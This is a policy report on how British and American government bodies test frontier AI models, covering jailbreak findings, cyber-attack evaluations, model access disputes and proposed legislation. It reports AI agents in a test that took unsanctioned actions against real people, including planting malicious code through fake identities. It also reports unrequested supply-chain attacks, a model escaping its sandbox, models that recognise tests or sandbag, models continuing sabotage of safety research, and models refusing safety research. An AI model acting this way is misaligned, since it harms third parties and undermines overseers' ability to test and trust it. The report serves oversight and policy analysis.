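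The British committee wants both protected channels for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reporting. These would work best together, because staff could tell officials about incidents that their company had failed to report. But officials would have to judge whether a warning was right. If it concerned what an unreleased model could do, they would probably need someone to test the model.

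## What government testers have found and what it changed

The British and American testing bodies now have three years of results to judge them by. The questions for each main result are whether the developer already knew about it, whether it led to a change in the model or its release, and whether any government acted on it. The answers are often not public, because developers do not have to explain why they changed a model.

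### Weak safeguards

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The Indian Express. In spring 2026, its red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT.

AISI measures how long its team takes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. This time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement by AISI's parent department, DSIT. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported that AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system, and that protection varied widely between companies.

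Developers knew that their safeguards were imperfect, but they seem not to have known about some of the specific weaknesses. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and its sibling Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI found. A company may look responsible for mentioning a government tester, but it has little reason to credit that tester with faults its own staff had already found. These credits are some of the best evidence that government testing adds to what companies know.

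Outsiders do not know how many of these weaknesses companies have since fixed. They also cannot tell how much of the 40-fold improvement is due to AISI, since companies strengthen safeguards for their own reasons too. In earlier rounds of another AISI test, models often refused to help with research on AI safety. In April 2026, AISI found almost no such refusals from two new Anthropic models. Anthropic may have fixed the problem because AISI raised it, or for some other reason.

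It is also unclear whether ministers acted on any particular weakness.

### The Mythos evaluation

AISI published its best-known result six days after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The result concerns Mythos Preview, the model's first version. AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States that had received this version for safety testing.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hidden-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also gave it ten attempts at the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

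AISI ran the same simulation on other models, and on a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. It also has a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. The table adds results from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and from Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*:

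| Model | Company network: full takeovers | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Chance could explain much of the difference between two, three and six takeovers, since each count comes from only ten attempts. The improvement on Cooling Tower is more convincing because no model had completed it before. But Mythos Preview's failure there in April was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems that came first.

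The simulations were also easier than many real targets because nobody was defending the networks and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended network.

Anthropic had withheld Mythos before AISI published anything, so the test did not alert the developer, and there is no public sign that it changed the terms of release. The test did check a claim by Anthropic that many people had reason to doubt. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. AISI's results partly support both sides, because Mythos Preview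 was a step up from earlier models but another company had one about as good within weeks.

Within days, the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, published an open letter telling company boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority. According to Wiggin, a law firm, the ministers cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* notes that they were repeating earlier calls, so they might have written a similar letter without the finding. The letter gave companies advice, such as getting certified for basic security and signing up for official warnings, and put no duty on Anthropic.

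Because AISI gives the same tasks to models from many companies, it can also measure trends. In November 2025, it estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI has also found that recent models with public weights perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Knowing the gap is useful to a minister deciding whether to ask a developer to delay a release, because it suggests how long defenders would have before anyone could download a similar model.

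### Nineteen actions on the live internet

In July 2026, AISI's own testing went wrong while it was comparing an existing simulated network with a new one. It ran its cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to see the most the models could do.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of these runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

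| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to push for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

These figures cannot show how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

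The design of AISI's test also contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve without going beyond the task. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and it had no dedicated live monitoring for the test. It discovered the problem on 28 July only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, though staff then stopped every run within an hour. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. The set-up was partly to blame, but some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

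OpenAI already knew from the Hugging Face attack that agents could break out of a test and attack a real company. But AISI had never seen a model try to deceive real people in this way. Seven months earlier, it had reported no spontaneous harmful behaviour in any model it tested. OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*, and Anthropic said it planned its own assessment of the transcripts, so it evidently expected to learn from them.

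Neither company has publicly tied a change in its models to the incident. AISI, however, tightened its control of internet access and began building monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently.

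### Two sets of results for Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation before its public release in September 2026. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to and the targets were outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

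By contrast, OpenAI reported that in its own tests in realistic browsing and office settings, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives figures from one simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, Astra looked for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did.

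Both results can be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered a wide range of tasks in which serious misbehaviour was very rare, while AISI studied one kind of attack without the filters that customers get. A company choosing an office assistant would care more about OpenAI's figures, and an official worried about attacks on widely used software would care more about AISI's. But an official who had read only OpenAI's summary would have concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to exceed its authority, and would have missed the important exception that AISI found.

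There is little public evidence that this exception affected the release. OpenAI had already based Astra's Critical rating, and the restrictions that came with it, on its own investigation. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations, adding that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". AISI's test may have contributed to this, but OpenAI did not say so in the change log. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, and no one has publicly credited AISI with that decision.

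When a newspaper reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, Britain's Cabinet Office publicly cited the Astra test as an example of AISI's close work with industry, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office's statement did not discuss what AISI had found.

### CAISI's record

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the public has seen much less of its work than of AISI's. In late 2024, under its earlier name, it published pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both conducted jointly with AISI.

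CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models. Besides testing GLM-5.2, it worked with AISI on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to AISI, the two bodies reported in July 2026 that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability, although the Trump administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments the month before. Washington can use such assessments to judge how far ahead American companies are, but they are less useful for deciding whether an American model is safe to release. There is no public sign that Moonshot changed anything in response.

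Transformer points out that the system cards that credit AISI with finding vulnerabilities do not credit CAISI with finding any. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies cannot describe in public, particularly if it tested the models in a classified setting. Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington. But outsiders have no published CAISI results to compare with AISI's.

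CAISI also seems to have had little influence on the American government's most drastic decision about a model, the Commerce Department's 2026 export controls on Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed its director, Chris Fall, on the model's capabilities. But Transformer reported that senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders fought over the decision, and that CAISI's evaluations hardly affected it. The centre also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6.

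### What a test can miss

Some of the gaps in these results would remain even if AISI and CAISI had more money and power.

One limit of these tests is that their results can go out of date quickly. Mythos Preview failed one simulation, but a newer version completed it a month later. The first version was also still making progress when it reached AISI's token budget, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger one.

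Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In April 2026, AISI gave several Anthropic models the beginning of an attempt to sabotage safety research and checked whether they would continue it. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7's result is hard to interpret, because it may have recognised the test and behaved well for that reason. AISI urged caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of evaluations.

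Hiding a test from an AI model is difficult. That same month, AISI put an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still named AISI, identified one of its operators and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research activity. The problem seems to be getting worse. In early December, OpenAI said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*.

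A model's beliefs about its situation matter more in tests for some dangers than for others. A model that completes a simulated attack has shown that it can, whatever it believed. Tests for misalignment, however, have to establish whether a model would misbehave when given the chance, and AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls these tests "still nascent".

Some behaviour appears only after people start using a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses early versions of Mythos that acted recklessly and deceptively while working on users' tasks. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted about its success on public websites. Anthropic could see such behaviour because it monitored the model in use, whereas an outside team with a few days of access could easily have missed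 it.

Testers also cannot assess models that developers do not submit. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit a new model for the second time in a month, and that AISI's researchers do not get information about how developers train their models.

Finally, testers do not yet share a method. Even AISI's own figures can be hard to compare. It gave Mythos Preview's success rate on expert cyber tasks as 73% in April, and as 68.6% when it later compared the model with GPT-5.5 on its advanced set of tasks. An international network of government institutes met in Seoul in July to continue working out best practice and to list open questions. In October, AISI published technical guidance for developers on gaps that appear as they train and evaluate models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier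 AI evaluation gaps*). Until institutes agree on more of their methods, a minister who gets different answers from two of them may not know whether they disagree about the model or only about how to test it.

### The letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's broadest warning came in a four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham had it published the next day. They warned him about the limits of current safety techniques and said they believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. They were particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. The Straits Times quotes them as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months".

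According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, AISI's evidence came from three years of its own research and from data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. Anthropic reported that Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

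The developers already knew these figures, and much of the data came from their internal estimates. No test of a finished model could have shown how much of a company's research AI was doing. AISI's contribution was to judge what the figures meant. Its staff had spent years getting past safeguards and had tested the systems developers use to monitor their models, so they could assess whether oversight was likely to keep up. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work, and mistakes those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. De Zoete and Burnikell also gave reasons progress might slow, including shortages of computing power and training data.

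They also warned that companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and that some models may never reach the market.

The letter had a more visible effect on government than any single test. On the day it came out, Burnham announced his plan for a G20 agreement and a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street. He had other reasons to act too. He had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the week before, a cyberattack he believed was AI-assisted had forced some Department for Work and Pensions services offline.

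Anthropic announced its six-week delay the same day, but no public evidence links the decision to the letter. AISI is now drafting voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing risks and being open about automated research.

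## Who decides whether government testers see a model

AISI could check Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview in April 2026 because Anthropic gave it the model. In September Anthropic released a later model in the same family, Mythos 5.1, but did not give it to AISI. AISI still had its staff, computers and tests, but it could not tell ministers anything first-hand about Mythos 5.1 because it had never run the model.

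### How deep the access goes

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that nobody can interpret a test result without knowing what access the testers had. They distinguish several depths:

| Depth of access | What testers get | What they can conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | They send the model questions and read its answers | The model can do whatever they have seen it do | Abilities they failed to draw out; failures on questions they never asked |
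| Grey-box | They also see some internal information, such as how likely the model thought each possible next word was | Roughly how close the model came to a different answer | Most of what happens inside the model |
| White-box | They can examine the weights and internal activity, and fine-tune the model | What a skilled attacker who stole or altered the model might get from it | Problems that current methods cannot recognise inside a network |
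| Outside-the-box | They see training data, code, internal test results and other records, and can question staff | Whether the developer ran sensible tests and what problems it already knew about | Anything missing from the records |

A black-box tester, who sees only a model's answers, can try a thousand ways of getting help with a weapon, fail each time, and still not know whether the next attempt would work. Testers with access to the weights can use software to calculate how small changes to a question would shift the answer, which lets them search for a way past a safeguard instead of guessing. They can also fine-tune the model to see what it does once its training to refuse has been undone.

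An experiment at Anthropic suggests that testers' access to a model affects what they can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, did not. Four teams are too few to prove much, and a real developer would not know in advance that there was something to find.

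Even with deeper access, testers may not be able to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers from AISI and elsewhere trained some models to underperform on purpose and had another team try to identify them. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the models' internals were more promising but still unreliable. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

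Developers worry that deep access could expose their weights to theft. Casper and colleagues reply that testers do not need a copy of the weights. A company can let them run white-box tools remotely or work in a secure room on its premises, and bind them by contract in either case. These precautions take time and money, but they make the risk of theft a stronger argument for controlling how testers work than for excluding them.

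AISI asks developers for helpful-only versions of their models and for the ability to fine-tune them, which goes well beyond black-box testing. It gets much less outside-the-box access, since developers do not tell its researchers how they train their models. This gap is serious because AISI's greatest worry in its letter to the Prime Minister was AI systems building other AI systems, and most of the evidence on that is in company records.

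### The dispute of autumn 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, only to approved partners. The announcement, quoted by Stan, described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the American government to bring in more partners at home and abroad. American testing bodies had access to the model, but according to Kelly, this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release testing. The Financial Times cited British officials who suspected a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

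De Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Britain had not been treated worse than other foreign countries. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and that his staff talked to Anthropic and other companies every day.

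On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham met Trump in New York the same day, during a visit to the United Nations where he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. He told business leaders there that he wanted a "single set of global principles and standards". Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard.

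Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the President on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company would comment.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

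The British government said it was still working closely with the United States and that the risks "do not stop at national borders". Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that he did not name all the models, and that ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The only model he named came from a company that was not part of the reported request, so his announcement does not establish whether AISI received Mythos 5.1.

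### What the company decided and what Washington decided

Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before anyone reported a White House request, so the episode may not have been entirely Trump's doing. The company has not explained its decision, and De Zoete's letter does not attribute a motive. Anthropic may have been following an earlier version of the same request, since it said it was coordinating wider access with the government. It may have been cautious because Washington had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals. Or it may have decided for commercial reasons to start with a few customers close to home.

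The evidence about the models launched on 22 September is firmer. The White House made a request, a British official confirmed it, and Anthropic appeared to be complying. Politico's report does not mention any legal order behind the request, and Anthropic and OpenAI could in principle have refused it, just as they could refuse AISI. But in practice a company has much more to fear from its home government, which regulates it, buys from it and can restrict its exports.

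The official's claim that this had always been American policy is hard to reconcile with AISI having received Mythos Preview in April and Astra before its September release. Both cases could fit a rule that the United States tests first, if American testers had already finished, but Business Standard describes the request as a change of policy. The difference matters to Britain because letting American testers go first delays AISI by days or weeks, whereas an unannounced policy could become stricter without warning.

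A government has a reasonable case for seeing its own country's models first. If a model can find unknown flaws in software, its home government would want to fix its own systems before those findings spread. Giving a model to a tester also carries some risk, as AISI's accident in July showed when agents in one of its tests attacked real people and organisations, though there is no sign that Washington had this in mind. These reasons support a short delay and careful handling, but not letting customers use a model before an ally has been able to test it and prepare. That is what happened with the models launched on 22 September, if the companies complied.

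### What each government can demand

Only the EU has a general legal power to examine frontier models:

| Government | Power to examine a model | If the developer refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself | Fines; the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Act covers models on the EU market |
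| United Kingdom | None for AISI, which relies on agreements | Nothing | The developer or its home government can end access at any time |
| United States | None for CAISI, which relies on agreements | Nothing in law, but the government has other ways to press a company | Access depends on the developer's goodwill and the administration's priorities |

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge whether it complies, or when the Commission needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. The Commission can request access through the company's ordinary interface or deeper technical access, including to the source code, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine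 a company that refuses access.

By early December 2026, the Commission's AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it would deal with a developer that refused access. The powers still give a developer that expects an inspection a reason to cooperate before it starts.

However, these powers might not have given official testers access to Mythos 5.1. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A company can therefore avoid an evaluation by not offering a model in the EU, though it would lose customers there. The Act also does not require companies to submit every model for official testing before release.

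American testers also depend on developers' consent. CAISI's agreements with developers and the White House Accord are voluntary, and the state laws in California and New York require reports but don't give officials a model to test. The federal government has shown, however, that it can stop others from getting a model. It can more easily keep foreign testers out than guarantee access for its own, although a developer would be reluctant to refuse the White House.

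Britain had trouble getting access to models before the autumn dispute. In May 2024, the Commons science committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models before release, even though companies had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley summit. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a company might embarrass it but would not give the institute access to its model.

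### The clause in the cyber bill

The British government took a step towards legal powers on 19 October 2026, a week after Narayan's announcement. It proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would settle the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

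Critics disagree about how much the clause would do. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with penalties for refusal. A model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company used the model or built something on its public weights. Smith also objects that the government introduced such wide powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament little time to examine them.

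In *Cyber security*, Miller complains that the clause does too little. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. His company, HelmGuard, found its own agents skipping required reviews and bringing in unapproved software, but he points out that none of this would have counted as an incident, because HelmGuard caught the worst of it in time. Companies would report such near misses voluntarily, if at all. When the bill reached the Commons, after the Lords had added AI agents to it, Chi Onwurah asked what kind of case the clause would cover. The minister had no example ready and said he might need to reply by letter.

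Smith and Miller could both be partly right, since a clause can cover many companies but apply only in narrow circumstances. On Miller's reading, the power applies only after something has gone wrong, so it might have helped British officials investigate an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Smith's reading comes closer to a right to test, but only for models used in services the bill covers, which excludes any model that nobody in Britain can use yet. On either reading, much depends on secondary legislation that does not exist.

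Two peers wanted to go further than the bill did. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, citing the Hugging Face attack. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules, because the bill covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure, but the government resisted a single regulator. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming".

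### Ten gaps

On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report, *Guardrails for growth*, lists ten weaknesses in British law, which SCL summarises:

1. no definition of unacceptable harms or of risk thresholds
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of developers' safety claims
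4. too little control over training, testing, internal use and containment
5. no mandatory, independently scrutinised assessment before companies deploy high-risk systems
6. no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses
7. no power to restrict or halt unsafe development and deployment
8. too few safeguards for models whose release nobody can reverse
9. inadequate liability and routes to compensation
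10. too little protection for whistleblowers.

The dispute over Mythos 5.1 exposed the second gap, access to models. Filling that gap alone would not achieve much, because a developer could ignore a demand for access unless someone could act on the refusal. The seventh gap, enforcement, therefore matters just as much. The first would also need attention, because a tester with full access can report what a model does but cannot tell a company that the model is too dangerous until ministers have decided where the limit lies.

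The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, AISI to supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from AISI, to enforce the rules. The regulator could require independent verification of a company's claims, pause dangerous training and tests, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, which would help because a test result holds only for the version of the model tested.

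Some of these powers would be much easier to use than others. A British regulator could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain and fine its British subsidiary, but it could hardly pause a training run in an American data centre if the company and the American government wanted the run to continue. The committee's proposal would therefore mostly cover training done in Britain, unless the regulator threatened to restrict access to the British market.

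Ministers have not accepted the case for such a law. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had already asked in September for an AI bill, a statutory oversight body and a legal footing for AISI. In its reply, the government committed to none of these and said it would keep the present framework under review, according to SCL. This is awkward for Burnham abroad, because one of the four guardrails he wants the G20 to adopt is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and his own experts have no right to do so.

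### Whether Britain could insist

A country without frontier developers has to offer companies something they want or threaten to take it away. Britain's most obvious asset is its market. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. A developer would then have to choose between cooperating with testers and giving up British revenue.

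The risk is that an AI company would leave Britain or release its models there late. Smith thinks this is already happening because of regulation, and cites a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, that compared releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. GovAI found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU.

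These figures give opponents of regulation less support than they seem to. Britain had no law on access to frontier models, so such a law cannot explain its 7%. Companies may have been worried about other rules, such as data protection, or may have treated Britain as part of a single European launch. If the same causes applied in the EU, the AI Act would explain something closer to the four-percentage-point difference than the full 11%. Even with the stricter law, the EU received 89% of releases without a delay.

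However, the study does not settle how companies would react to a demand for access. Smith cited it in October 2026, less than three months after the Commission's enforcement powers began, so it offers little evidence of what happens when a regulator uses them. A percentage of releases also counts a minor update the same as a major new model. If the missing 7% included the models best at finding security flaws, the loss would be much greater than the number suggests. Smith gives the example of a vulnerability in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites, which someone found using OpenAI's tools in the week she wrote. British organisations without such tools would have to wait for others to find the flaws in their software.

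Market size affects who would win such a contest. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 70 million, so a developer would lose much less by leaving Britain. But whatever the market's size, other governments would notice that the company had given up a rich country rather than let experts examine its model, and might wonder why. Leaving would look particularly unreasonable if Britain had asked for little, such as two weeks with a model before its British release under agreed security rules.

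Computing power would be a slower route. In The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Tom Ough of UnHerd suggests that Britain could narrow the gap with America and China by working on open-weight models and massively expanding its data centres. A country that hosted a large share of a developer's computers would have some bargaining power. But American firms and overseas chipmakers dominate the industry, and the House of Lords has only begun an inquiry into Britain's computing needs. It is taking evidence until 15 January 2027. Even a successful expansion would come too late for models that developers are training now.

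Britain already has an asset in AISI's skill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, which developers get for free. They also think AISI could be an honest broker on technical questions, such as how countries might verify an agreement, because Britain is not an AI superpower. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines.

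Yet AISI's usefulness to developers gave it little protection in the autumn. Anthropic had publicly credited AISI with finding weaknesses in Mythos but still withheld Mythos 5.1 from it. Developers can get similar help from American officials or non-profit evaluators, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect this competition to grow. AISI's usefulness may have helped to restore access within weeks, but Narayan attributed the restoration to conversations with the Americans. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

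Britain could improve its position more by working with allies than by acting alone. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies similar to AISI. If several of them made access a condition of sale and accepted one another's test results, a developer would face one examination instead of many, and would have to give up a large part of its market to avoid it. The business committee wants ministers to publish their aims for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency within three months, including cooperation on model access. It also warns that seeking an international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

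Any G20 agreement would need the consent of the United States, which asked companies to hold models back. An agreement among countries without frontier developers would not need US consent, but companies would then face a legal duty to share a model and a US request not to. Some developers might welcome the duty, because it would give them a reason they lacked in September to refuse the request. If the United States turned its request into a legal order, companies could comply with both laws only by keeping the model off the allies' markets, and the allies would lose both the model and the test.

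### Models that need no permission

Government testers do not need an agreement with the developer to assess a model with public weights. AISI and CAISI could assess Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, because anyone could download it. Testers get white-box access to such a model, can fine-tune it and can repeat each other's work. The developer cannot withdraw their access, even if a government asks it to. But testers cannot assess the model before release, and if they find a danger afterwards, copies that have already been downloaded cannot be recalled.

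Open-weight models also give a country that has lost access to closed models a rough idea of what those models can do. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, so if Britain could test only open models, it would learn what the leading closed models could do in cyberattacks roughly half a year late. It would learn much less about how a particular company's safeguards work, since those are part of the closed product, and nothing about models that companies keep for themselves.

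## Whether governments can recruit and pay for the experts they need

A government needs skilled people to test AI models, even models that anyone can download. These people can usually earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. Britain and the United States have both tried to hire them, with very different amounts of money.

### Budgets and staff

| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
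| Regular funding | £66 million a year (June 2026) | $10 million a year (fiscal years 2024 to 2026) |
| Extra money | £120 million, announced in October 2026 | $10 million, awarded in July 2024 and spread over two years |
| Staff | About 250 (March 2026), including more than 100 technical staff (June 2026) | Less than a third of AISI's number (mid-2026) |
| Technical pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 (August 2026) | Limited by federal pay ceilings (2025) |

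Published comparisons of the two budgets disagree. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at roughly $1.33 to the pound. Transformer counts $15 million for CAISI, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. On that count, AISI has 5.9 times as much. Without the loan, the ratio is 8.8, so "one-eighth" is a rough figure. The lower ratio is a better guide to what CAISI can spend this year, but the higher one is a better guide to later years because the loan was a single award, which the General Services Administration announced in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).

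The gap will probably widen. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises AISI an additional £120 million but does not say over what period. If spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's budget by about 60%. AISI may struggle to spend all of it on hiring, because other new bodies will want similar people. The same Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). It also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats.

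AISI also has priority access to national computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. In the United States, the Department of Energy has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI there or to another department with relevant expertise.

### How AISI hires people for less money

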